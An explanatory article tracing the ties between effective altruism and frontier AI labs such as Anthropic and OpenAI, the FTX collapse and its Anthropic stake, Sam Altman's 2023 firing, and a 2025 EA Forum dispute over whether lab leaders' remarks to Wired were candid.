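# How frontier AI labs distanced themselves from effective altruism after FTX

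## How the labs and effective altruism were connected when FTX collapsed

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and social movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. It took shape around 2011, and reducing risk from artificial intelligence is now one of its main causes. Several frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, drew early money, staff and ideas from EA. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, drew the most. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, ruining the reputation of its co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried, until then the movement's most famous donor. Over the following years lab leaders played down their links with EA, and people inside and outside the movement argued about whether they did so honestly. Much of that argument concerns facts that predate the collapse.

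### The movement and its money

EA grew out of the practical question of which charity does the most good with a fixed sum of money. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded in 2007, answers it with estimates such as the cost of averting one death. Giving What We Can asks people to publicly pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it. The largest EA-linked grantmaker is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which Karnofsky led for years. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. These circles overlapped from early on. When GiveWell (2011) published a guest post by Tuna, she was on its board and was president of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation.

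Comparing causes also led effective altruists from vaccines to AI. If a catastrophe could kill everyone and few people are working to prevent it, even a small reduction in its probability may seem a better use of money than a proven health programme. Many effective altruists also give great weight to future generations, which raises the stakes further. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it would spend heavily for a fairly small chance of a very large effect, and thought the cause would matter most if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist in the movement, told the news agency AFP that the turn to AI had at first put him off a little, in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). In the same article, Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that global health and development had received much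 more money than AI for many years.

### Five kinds of tie

A lab can be tied to effective altruism in five ways. Its leaders may share the movement's ideas. Its people may come from the movement's organisations, or live or socialise with those who run them. It may take money from the movement's donors. Figures in the movement may hold formal power over it, through a board seat or a trusteeship. Its leaders may also call themselves effective altruists.

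None of these five connections guarantees another. Someone can come to fear an AI catastrophe through a career in machine learning without ever meeting an effective altruist. An investor can buy shares that carry no say in how the company is run. A director can sit on the board of a lab whose staff mostly ignore that director's philosophy. Self-description is the least tied to the others, because a person can hold the ideas, sign the pledge and work among friends from the movement while declining the name. Such people are usually called "EA-adjacent". A lab leader's denial of being an effective altruist may therefore be true, yet a listener can learn very little from it about ideas, people, money or governance.

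### Dario Amodei and GiveWell

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was interested in the ideas behind effective altruism before the movement had a name. In 2007 he was a 24-year-old doctoral student in physics at Princeton. A school friend told the New York Times, in a profile that Estadão published in Portuguese as *Quem é Dario Amodei, o CEO da Anthropic*, that Amodei had become obsessed with Ray Kurzweil's prediction that machines would overtake the human brain. By the same account, he was reading GiveWell's online forums and blogs such as Overcoming Bias, where writers discussed whether AI might exterminate humanity. Those blogs were part of rationalism, a movement that grew up alongside effective altruism and tries to apply dispassionate reasoning to everything.

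Dario Amodei described his own giving in *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)*, which GiveWell published on its blog in June 2010. He had found GiveWell in 2008 through a link on an economics blog and had given $10,000 through its pledge fund. In the post, he explained how he chose between two charities, VillageReach and Stop TB. VillageReach improved the delivery of child vaccines, at an estimated $545 per infant death averted. Stop TB gave governments money for tuberculosis treatment, at between $150 and $750 per death averted, mostly among adults. Amodei judged an adult's death to be perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's, so Stop TB was the better choice on cost alone.

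He then asked what could go wrong. VillageReach tracked its deliveries by phone, powered the refrigerators and measured vaccination rates against controls. Stop TB gave drugs to governments whose work he could not inspect. That left the two charities about equal, with perhaps a small edge to VillageReach. He chose VillageReach for the $10,000 because funding a small, careful organisation would encourage other charities to work the same way. He hoped the money would save 20 children.

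Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, quoted Amodei's remark about infants as an example of how effective altruists think and called such arithmetic alienating. It is certainly an example, though the weighting favoured the charity that Amodei turned down. In the comments under the post, Karnofsky defended the weighting by citing research on public attitudes, and Toby Ord, the philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, told him that the research did not support it. Two of the movement's founders were therefore examining Amodei's reasoning more than a year before anyone called it effective altruism. Because the label did not yet exist, the post cannot settle how he described himself.

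Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. In December 2012, GiveWell (2012) compiled notes of a conversation with him, the AI researcher Paul Christiano and six others. By early 2017, Amodei and Christiano both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, when OpenAI was a small non-profit, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to it of $30 million over three years. Karnofsky was to join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Good Ventures also lists the grant on its site. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) records a grant that October to one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk, for $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what OpenAI received.

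The critic Ben Hoffman, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, described the grant as the purchase of a board seat. Open Philanthropy, a leading EA funder, gave a similar explanation. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from what the money would pay for, and Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend), policy analysis and good basic research. Hoffman and Open Philanthropy agreed that the grant paid for a role in governing the lab, but disagreed about whether this kind of influence would make anyone safer.

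Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, later Anthropic's president. The disclosure does not spell out that Open Philanthropy had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the labs most worth being close to largely on the advice of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI. These overlaps made personal and financial ties hard to separate, though they do not prove bad judgement, since few people outside the labs knew the field well in 2017.

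Under its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such details by default five months later, in August 2017. It also removed most of the old ones from its site, saying that some had needlessly intruded on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few, including those that readers needed to understand the case for a grant. The OpenAI disclosure stayed up, so Open Philanthropy itself is the source for the shared house and the engagement.

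Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei married in 2017. Their wedding website, which Shultz quotes, described them as "both excited about effective altruism". No Anthropic founder came closer than this in those years to calling themselves an effective altruist, although the phrase expresses enthusiasm for the ideas without claiming membership.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, but the board still had ties to effective altruism when FTX collapsed. Its members included Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley, a trustee of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy's write-up named DeepMind, the London lab that Google owns, as the only other organisation that clearly met the funder's criteria. This is evidence only of the funder's interest, and the write-up gives no sign of a comparable arrangement with DeepMind.

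### Anthropic's founders and first investors

Seven people, led by the Amodei siblings, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust them with such a powerful technology. Some added that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had clashed personally. Most effective altruists concerned with AI would have recognised the group's worries about safety, but a person did not have to be an effective altruist to share them.

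Anthropic's personal ties to EA are harder to dismiss. According to the New York Times profile, the five founders besides the Amodeis had all moved in rationalist and EA circles. Shultz, citing another Times article, adds that some of them had shown a strong interest in EA while sharing a house in San Francisco. Nolan found that most early employees came from the AI safety community and that many came from EA. One of them, the philosopher Amanda Askell, had been the 67th person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. In its first two years, Anthropic therefore recruited heavily from a small community where EA ideas were widely shared, though this does not make it an EA organisation in the way that GiveWell is.

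Anthropic's early money also came from people connected to effective altruism. Its first large funding round raised $124 million in 2021, and the investors included Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk. Bankman-Fried then invested $500 million, about four times the size of that round. Formal power over the company is a separate matter from funding. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint some of Anthropic's directors, became public only in 2023.

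### FTX and its Anthropic shares

Bankman-Fried had been the face of EA, and in 2022 his FTX Future Fund quickly became one of the movement's main sources of grants. FTX, once the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, failed that November, leaving customers short by about $8 billion, investors by $1.7 billion and lenders by $1.3 billion. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict on 12 June 2026 (Neumeister 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). The judges found that he had publicly reassured customers while spending their deposits on property, political donations and investments.

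Effective altruism had grown steadily until FTX collapsed. According to AFP, the collapse badly damaged the movement, and several difficult years followed. Bankman-Fried had presented his fortune as a means of doing good, so his fraud reflected badly on the philosophy as well as on him. People who had taken his money or called themselves effective altruists had a reason to distance themselves.

Anthropic had taken $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder. The crypto news site Unchained says an FTX subsidiary called Clifton Bay bought the stake in 2021, though Anthropic announced the funding round, its Series B, only in April 2022. Reports also disagree about the size of the stake. Unchained puts it at 8 percent, but Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) gives a company valuation of $3.4 billion at the time, which would make a $500 million stake nearly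 15 percent. The lower figure is probably what remained after later investors diluted the holding.

As FTX collapsed, users of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, tried to work out what this meant for control of Anthropic. In *If FTX is liquidated who ends up controlling Anthropic*, one user estimated that all the Series B investors together held about 14 percent of the company, and wondered whether a new owner of FTX's part would get a board seat. The worry was reasonable, because the bankruptcy estate was about to sell a large shareholding that had belonged to a sympathetic donor to the highest bidder.

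In March 2024, sixteen months after the collapse, the estate agreed to sell about two thirds of its Anthropic shares for $884 million, according to CoinDesk's *FTX to Sell $884M of Anthropic Shares to Two Dozen Institutional Investors* (2024). The largest buyer, a company belonging to Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, took 16.7 million shares at $30 each, for almost exactly what FTX had paid for its whole stake. The other buyers included the trading firm Jane Street and funds managed by Fidelity. The estate then sold its last 15 million shares, also at $30 each, for $452 million, with the venture capital fund G Squared as the largest buyer, according to Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in 450 million sale*. Reports of this second sale, carried by Binance, date from 2 June 2024.

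The two sales brought in about $1.3 billion, a gain of more than $800 million but well below the more than $2 billion that Axios had thought possible in February. The proceeds equalled roughly a sixth of what FTX's customers had lost. The writer Molly White notes that the Anthropic investment substantially helped to repay them, and Bankman-Fried has long maintained that FTX was always solvent. The appeals court was not persuaded, partly because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2025 that a person commits fraud by using a material lie to draw someone into a contract. For about nineteen months after the collapse, Anthropic had a bankrupt exchange among its shareholders, and during those months its leaders first had to say in public what they thought of effective altruism.

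## What lab leaders said about effective altruism from 2023 to March 2025

### Dario Amodei's answer in July 2023

Dario Amodei said on a New York Times podcast dated 21 July 2023 that he did not consider himself an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it", Shultz reports. FTX had failed eight months earlier, and Bankman-Fried was awaiting trial.

Amodei declined the effective altruist label but accepted many of the movement's ideas. This understated his ties, since he had signed the Giving What We Can pledge and advised Open Philanthropy, but it at least made clear that he knew the movement and agreed with much of it. Some of his staff were more open, wearing clothing from effective altruist conferences to the office and talking about "x-risk", the movement's shorthand for threats to humanity's survival.

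Elsewhere in the technology industry, people were dropping the name altogether. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao writes that EA went out of fashion as quickly as it had come in, while its social networks, values and vocabulary survived. She also describes an opposing camp, effective accelerationism or "e/acc". It began largely as a joke at EA's expense, and its followers came to believe they had a moral duty to advance technology as fast as possible. Some people in these circles saw Anthropic and OpenAI as representing the two camps. An AI executive who accepted the EA label in 2023 therefore invited questions about Bankman-Fried and took a side in a dispute over how fast to build AI.

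### OpenAI's denial

OpenAI went further than Amodei in mid-November 2023, days before its board fired Altman. When the technology news site VentureBeat asked about the board's links to effective altruism, an OpenAI spokesman answered, "None of our board members are effective altruists." He added that the "non-employee board members are not effective altruists", according to *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*, an opinion article in The Daily Beast.

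Gizmodo's *‘Magic Intelligence in the Sky’*, which also appeared before the firing, mocked the denial. It cited Helen Toner's 2020 post on an effective altruism website about staying motivated under the weight of the world's problems, and Tasha McCauley's seat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism's host charity. The Daily Beast added that Toner had given several talks at EA conferences and had succeeded Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. It also reported that both women were directors of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that grew out of an Oxford institute on existential risk.

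None of this strictly contradicts the spokesman if he meant only the label. But Amodei, speaking for himself, had volunteered his sympathy, while the spokesman was answering for six people and, as quoted, acknowledged no connection.

People inside OpenAI were already worried about its association with effective altruism. Press reports after the crisis described talk of removing Toner from the board, partly so that newspapers would stop portraying the company as a group of effective altruists.

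Hao writes that many people were unsure of Altman's allegiance because he had seemed sympathetic to both camps at different times. Fortune (2024) said that Altman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had "paid lip service to EA principles".

### The firing of Sam Altman

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. OpenAI (2023) said he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement gave no example and did not mention effective altruism or any danger from the company's products. The four remaining directors were Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. On 21 November the company agreed to take Altman back, and only D'Angelo kept his seat.

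The board gave little explanation for the firing, so commentators offered their own. On 20 November, Fortune (2023) compared OpenAI with FTX but called OpenAI's case more complicated. Vinod Khosla, who says he was OpenAI's first venture investor, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication. In *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that misplaced fear of existential risk was holding back human potential. A week after the firing, McMillan and Seetharaman (2023) wrote in *How Effective Altruism Split Silicon Valley* that the movement had divided employees and executives across AI companies.

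Some evidence supported this reading. Two of the four directors had long-standing ties to the movement. Toner and Altman had also clashed that autumn, after she co-wrote an academic paper that praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot. The board chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, as its second interim chief executive. He had said in September that he would cut the pace of AI development from a ten to a two. Staff complained in an open letter that the board had called destroying the company consistent with its mission. The Daily Beast concluded that the firing was about ideology and that talk of misconduct was a pretext.

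The vote count weakens that account. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, held two of the six board seats, so Toner and McCauley needed both Sutskever and D'Angelo for a majority to remove Altman. The news site Semafor addressed this by counting D'Angelo as a third director with deep EA ties, because he had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company Asana and had voiced similar worries about AI.

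Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* checked that claim. None of the long-time effective altruists its author asked thought D'Angelo was one of them. His name had never appeared on the EA Forum, whereas Toner's had appeared 87 times and McCauley's 24. Forum mentions are a crude measure of belief, but effective altruists discuss their movement so much that they would probably have mentioned a sympathiser on OpenAI's board. The article also called OpenAI's denial about its directors "bullshit", so its author was probably not trying to play down the movement's involvement.

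Obsolete also objected to treating fear of AI as a sign that someone was an effective altruist, since Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking had worried about superintelligent machines too. In May 2023, Altman and D'Angelo had both signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Ideas that both sides professed cannot by themselves explain why the board fired Altman, though Fortune called the affair an "EA vs. EA showdown". OpenAI's unusual structure also matters, because its directors owed their duty to humanity and not to investors or employees. A director could conclude from that duty alone that the mission came before the company's survival.

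### What the former directors said

Toner gave her account to the Wall Street Journal on 7 December 2023. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reports that she declined to discuss the specific events behind the firing but said it had been about a lack of trust, not AI safety. "Our goal in firing Sam was to strengthen OpenAI," she told the newspaper. After stepping down, she had written on X, "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". She stood by the idea that even the company's collapse might be consistent with its mission. These remarks do not show whether Toner considered herself an effective altruist. McCauley said even less at the time, according to Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*.

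The day after Toner's interview, a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's firing. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust had led to the firing and that the previous board's public explanation was accurate. It found that the firing was not caused by concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. It also found that the directors had acted within their authority, but hastily and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct had not required his removal.

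The review calls for some caution because its client, OpenAI, had already taken Altman back. But his opponents gave much the same explanation for his firing. In her first long interview, in May 2024, Toner accused him of repeated dishonesty (Fortune, 2024). That month she and McCauley also warned against leaving AI companies to govern themselves. Members of the new board replied in the Economist that the review had ruled out safety concerns as the cause of the firing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). This did not fully answer Toner's complaint that Altman had misled the board. Both women testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2026), and former directors again faulted Altman's honesty and integrity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*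 (2026).

People who disagreed bitterly about whether Altman deserved to be fired all attributed the decision to the board's loss of trust in him. That is strong evidence against the simplest EA explanation, that the directors removed him to slow AI down. EA may still have influenced the decision less directly. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous has more reason to mind when the person building it withholds information, and Toner and McCauley had spent years in circles where people expected AI to be dangerous.

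### Anthropic's ties by early 2025

The crisis ended the formal role that people from the movement had held in OpenAI since the 2017 grant. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined D'Angelo on the new board. In March 2024 OpenAI added three more directors, who had experience running large organisations and no significant connection to EA. Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, told Semafor that the crisis had shown how fragile voluntary, EA-motivated governance schemes were, and that the world should not rely on them.

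In March 2025, all three trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had links to effective altruism. Zachary Robinson had the closest tie, since he was chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's central organisation, while sharing the power to choose Anthropic's directors. Neil Buddy Shah, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, had been a managing director at GiveWell and had spoken at several of the movement's main conferences. Kanika Bahl was chief executive of Evidence Action, a health charity that GiveWell had supported for years. Shah and Bahl came from the global health side of EA, so their careers show little about their views on AI.

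Karnofsky, a co-founder of both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025. His wife was president of the company, which was valued at $60 billion, and his brother-in-law was chief executive. Anthropic did not announce the hire. Mathews and Goldman (2025) broke the story on 13 February in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, after he had updated his LinkedIn profile, and Anthropic confirmed it to them. His title, "member of technical staff", sounds junior, but he reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. He was helping with safety planning for highly advanced systems and with the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the dangers of increasingly powerful models.

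The financial ties had changed too. FTX no longer held shares in Anthropic, and Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. People outside the company knew of the pledge mainly from a passing mention in a recorded conversation among the founders, and they understood it to mean the founders' Anthropic shares. Effective altruists encourage giving on this scale, but a pledge to give away most of one's wealth does not by itself commit the money to the movement's causes.

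### The Wired remarks of March 2025

Levy (2025) asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism for *If Anthropic Succeeds, a Nation of Benevolent AI Geniuses Could Be Born*, a profile of Anthropic that Wired published on 28 March 2025. "I'm not the expert on effective altruism," she said. "I don't identify with that terminology." Her impression was that it was "a bit of an outdated term".

"I definitely have met people here who are effective altruists," Amanda Askell, who shapes the character of the Claude models, told Levy, "but it's not a theme of the organization or anything." Levy doesn't quote either woman as saying that Anthropic "is not an EA company".

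Amodei was speaking mostly about herself. Only she could say whether she identified with the terminology in 2025, and her view may have changed since 2017, when she used it on her wedding website. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, she had also described her brother as a very early fan of GiveWell. Whether her remark about expertise was accurate depends on what she meant by an expert. She had not made a career in the movement, but her husband was one of the people who built it.

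In March 2025 the Centre for Effective Altruism still used the term in its name, and its chief executive was one of Anthropic's trustees. But Hao describes how many people in the technology industry stopped calling themselves effective altruists after FTX, so someone who spent her days among them could well have thought the term was outdated.

Askell acknowledged that effective altruists worked at Anthropic and denied only that the philosophy was a theme of the company's culture. The company's first stated value, which commits it to decisions that "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run", might suggest otherwise. Most effective altruists would endorse that value, but a company could adopt it without being influenced by them. Anthropic had also hired a researcher to lead work on model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have experiences that matter morally. Few people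 outside EA circles were discussing that question at the time.

Neither woman was quoted expressing the sympathy for the movement's ideas that Dario Amodei had expressed in 2023. Anthropic may have grown more careful about the subject, or Levy may simply have been talking to different people. Directly after quoting Daniela Amodei, he noted that her husband had co-founded one of the movement's most prominent philanthropic organisations and had joined Anthropic that January. After quoting Askell, he mentioned that her former husband, William MacAskill, had helped start the movement. Readers on social media and the EA Forum quickly drew attention to the contrast.

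## The 2025 argument over honesty and what it meant for staff

Two days after Wired published its profile, the pseudonymous EA Forum user burner2 (2025) posted *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, accusing Anthropic of playing down its origins. burner2 took the title from the OpenAI board's complaint about Altman and listed the pledges, investors, trustees and shared house that tied Anthropic to the movement. The post drew nearly ninety comments.

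The Amodeis were free not to identify with effective altruism, burner2 wrote, and Anthropic had no need to brand itself as an EA organisation. But burner2 called it dishonest to suggest that no strong ties existed, and said the company could have answered questions about them by saying that EA principles motivated many of its staff. burner2 inferred from the Wired answers that Anthropic had made "a communications decision to distance itself" because the EA name had acquired bad associations.

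The complaint mattered to burner2 mainly as a question of trust. Many people regard Anthropic as the most responsible frontier lab, and burner2 accepted that it invests heavily in safety and seems to mean it. But if its leaders were evasive about facts anyone could look up, burner2 had less reason to expect honesty from them when the stakes were higher. Lukas Gloor, a commenter who had been inclined to excuse Anthropic's compromises, came to a similar view. He thought people fit to resist the temptations of power should find it comparatively easy not to distort the truth. Another commenter, Jason, said he learned almost nothing from the episode because executives of companies that size nearly always talk this way, though he added that this did not make it acceptable.

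### Literally false or only misleading

Lorenzo Buonanno defended the two women as honest within an hour of the post. burner2 replied that a statement can be literally true and still mislead someone who knows nothing about Anthropic. Whether the Wired remarks count as honest depends on whether honesty requires only literal truth or also requires not misleading such readers.

Daniela Amodei's remark "I'm not the expert on effective altruism" provoked the most anger. Nick Laing found it hard to see as anything but a lie and guessed that she would easily beat him in a quiz on the subject. A user called Buck objected that marrying an expert does not make anyone an expert. That is fair, but her wedding website also defined effective altruism in a sentence and asked guests to give to charities that GiveWell recommended. The remark is probably true if read strictly, since very few people could claim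 to be *the* expert. But a stranger would take it to mean that she knew little about the movement, which is very hard to believe.

Even Laing accepted that, at least by 2025, she did not identify with the terminology. The sentence is misleading only because it leaves out her past. Another commenter, Mjreard, argued that someone who has stopped being an effective altruist should at least acknowledge having been one, and preferably explain what changed.

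She presented the claim that the term was outdated as her impression, which makes it harder to test. One commenter suggested she might sincerely think the real EA was an earlier movement that had since died. A reader new to the subject would more likely conclude, wrongly, that effective altruism had faded away.

Askell's remark is the easiest to defend as literally true and probably the most misleading about the company. It is hard to prove or disprove that a philosophy is "a theme" of an organisation. But burner2 thought an uninformed reader would picture somewhere like Google, where you might run into an effective altruist in the cafeteria. That reader would not guess that many of Askell's colleagues were effective altruists, or had gone into AI safety for EA reasons. David Mathers thought she had deep links to the movement but did not accuse her of dishonesty. Her remark was about the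 company, she had never denied being an effective altruist, and her personal website still displayed her Giving What We Can membership.

### The defence and the replies to it

Buonanno's main argument was that "effective altruism" can mean a social community or a wish to do good. In his reading, the two women had declined to identify with the community but had always professed the wish to do good. He imagined a Catholic who founds a company with some Catholic investors and staff, then loses the faith. Ten years later, the founder could honestly say that the company was not Catholic, although some employees were, and giving to charity would not prove that the founder secretly still believed. Buonanno also thought it bad for the movement if everyone who dealt with it were held responsible for life for whatever it did next.

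The analogy works well for identity but less well for "I'm not the expert", because the imaginary founder never pretends to know little about Catholicism. David Manheim said Buonanno had ignored that statement. Gloor said he had never objected to people changing what they call themselves. The clumsy attempt to play down a past association looked shady to him, and he would have been just as annoyed if it had concerned something other than EA.

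Buonanno also argued that old pledges prove little. Dario Amodei and Askell had signed theirs more than ten years earlier, when the movement was very different, and the 46th signatory had since said that EA became too stupid for him. Mathers doubted that Askell resembled that signatory, because Askell had written her doctoral thesis on how ethics should handle infinities, a favourite EA problem, and had moved into AI in 2018, when few philosophers with good academic prospects did so. Mathers admitted that he had no direct evidence of her motives. Buonanno also questioned whether Kanika Bahl's post as a trustee counted as a tie to EA, since she had worked in global health before EA existed and accepting a grant does not make someone an effective altruist. He then found that the movement's funders had been her charity's main source of money for many years, and conceded that the link was stronger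 than he had thought. The age of a pledge does not affect who the trustees were in March 2025.

Wired also chose what to print, and the disputed quotations came to 44 words. Buonanno pointed out that the article had mentioned the early investors' links to EA just before them. burner2 answered that the journalist had put that in, so it could not count as candour on Anthropic's part. Nobody in the argument knew exactly what question Levy had asked. Askell replied in January 2026 in a post on X, which Gloor copied into the thread. She wrote that her statement "was (and is) true" and had come from a much longer and better explanation that she could not make Wired print. Her account is plausible and, if true, means she did not intend to mislead, but the published remark is just as misleading.

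Dylan Richardson saw only "a single slightly odd sentence" by Daniela Amodei. A user called Yarrow agreed that one interview could not establish a pattern, and complained that the post's title implied one. Another commenter pointed out that the title was a joke, but Yarrow replied that the body of the post made the same claim in earnest. burner2 had produced no memo, instruction or second interview. Two people giving similar answers for the same article is some evidence of a shared habit, but weak evidence of a company policy, especially as Dario Amodei had freely expressed his sympathy for EA in 2023.

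Some commenters thought the wedding website should have been off limits. Ben West said that every circle he had belonged to would consider citing it a low blow, and that people had turned down leadership jobs in EA because they did not want the forum scrutinizing their private lives. Jason disagreed in this case, arguing that a wedding website has an audience in the hundreds and no promise of confidentiality, and that a powerful AI executive's views on EA are a matter of public interest.

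### Does distancing protect a reputation?

Much of the thread was about whether evasion was prudent. Mjreard argued that it fails even as public relations, because hostile critics take it as a sign that the association is shameful. He said that hardly anyone outside the movement thought about EA except critics acting in bad faith. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought this was wrong about Silicon Valley, where he said many people disliked EA because of Bankman-Fried and because they believed, falsely in his view, that it was behind Altman's firing. Mjreard admitted to exaggerating and guessed that perhaps a fifth of people in technology had heard of EA, but he maintained that evasive answers had helped give it a bad reputation. Neither had survey evidence. The Wired episode supports Mjreard, since two guarded answers probably drew far more attention to Anthropic's ties than a plain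 acknowledgement would have.

West was more concerned about how evasion harms everyone else. He described EA as a commons from which organisations draw money and staff, and argued that if they never say they benefited, people will underestimate its value and stop supporting it. Buonanno answered that Anthropic gave a great deal back through safety research, the gains of its early investors and the founders' promised donations. West granted this and reworded his comment, but still thought that messages like the Wired quotations left people unaware of how useful the commons was. Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, blamed part of the damage to EA's reputation on individuals' cautious reactions to FTX, which protected each of them but left the others to bear the harm.

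Richardson defended Anthropic. He wrote that a business full of Mormons is very different from one that calls itself "a Mormon company", and that a private firm that swears allegiance to a movement usually harms both. A charity can close if it finds a better use for its money, as EA principles might recommend, but he argued that a company with shareholders cannot. He thought Anthropic could therefore talk about AI safety without mentioning EA. When Yarrow asked whether this amounted to endorsing dishonesty, Richardson said no, but conceded that Amodei should have been clear about her own history before changing the subject. This brought him close to the position of burner2, who had never asked Anthropic to adopt the EA name.

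Individual researchers have similar reasons to avoid the effective altruist label. In the forum thread *Dan Hendrycks and EA*, about another AI safety researcher's relationship with the movement, one commenter noted that no authority decides who is an effective altruist, so people can accept or reject the identity themselves. The commenter guessed that publicly claiming it didn't benefit most established AI safety researchers, so those with serious reservations had little reason to claim it.

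### The habit of disowning the label

Anthropic was not alone in this. Mjreard wrote a longer essay about people who would happily have called themselves effective altruists before November 2022 but afterwards called themselves "EA-adjacent". He considered several explanations, including bad advice from communications consultants and a fear of guilt by association learned from the campus politics of the 2010s. He also thought some people used their own definition of the term, telling themselves that real effective altruists were reckless utilitarians and that they therefore did not qualify. Anyone who asked if they were effective altruists usually meant something like "the people who go to the conferences".

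His preferred explanation was trauma. Early members had watched EA grow from a student philosophy club into a global movement with more than $40 billion behind it, then lose over half of that money within days. Because EA was central to their lives, he argued, they assumed outsiders blamed them too, when most outsiders had barely noticed it. Mjreard did not call the Wired answers lies, but he suggested alternatives that kept some distance without being evasive. For instance, Amodei could have said that her husband was prominent in EA circles while her own involvement was limited to donations.

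He labelled the essay speculation, and the replies to it suggest that trauma is at most part of the explanation. One commenter had pulled away from the movement well before FTX failed, after its leaders dismissed a complaint. Another said that many people working on EA causes in Britain had avoided the label before 2020 because they thought of effective altruism as a question, not an identity. A third pointed to a disagreement specific to Anthropic. Many effective altruists still debate whether anyone should try to build human-level AI, and a person working at a frontier lab has already taken a position on that.

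*The soul of EA is in trouble* described a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identified solely as people working on AI safety. According to the post, they believed that EA had pointed them to the right problem but had nothing more to teach them, and that a niche ideology would make it harder to build large political alliances. Someone could leave EA for these reasons without being afraid or ashamed. Not everyone made the same choice. In April 2025, Nanda condemned the FTX fraud in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* and said it did not change his support for looking for the most effective ways to do good.

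### An employee answers, and two people explain why they joined

The best evidence about Anthropic's culture came from an employee who commented on burner2's post on 1 April 2025 under the name RavenclawPrefect. The employee wrote that they identified as an EA, knew many colleagues who did, and got enormous value from the community. The employee described Anthropic as "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company", though vastly less so than a real EA organisation. They thought the Wired quotations gave "a pretty misleading picture" when read in isolation, and wished the company's communications were less evasive. They also thought some of the comments were uncharitable, because it is hard to look good when a journalist is hunting for damaging remarks, and noted that much of the fiercest opposition to Anthropic also came from effective altruists.

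This comes from one pseudonymous person, who claimed no special insight into the founders. But someone who liked working there had little apparent reason to invent the criticism, and it supports burner2's reading of Askell's remark over Buonanno's. It also suggests that effective altruists at Anthropic could speak up about the label in 2025, at least under a pseudonym. Whether to work there at all was a harder question for people in the movement.

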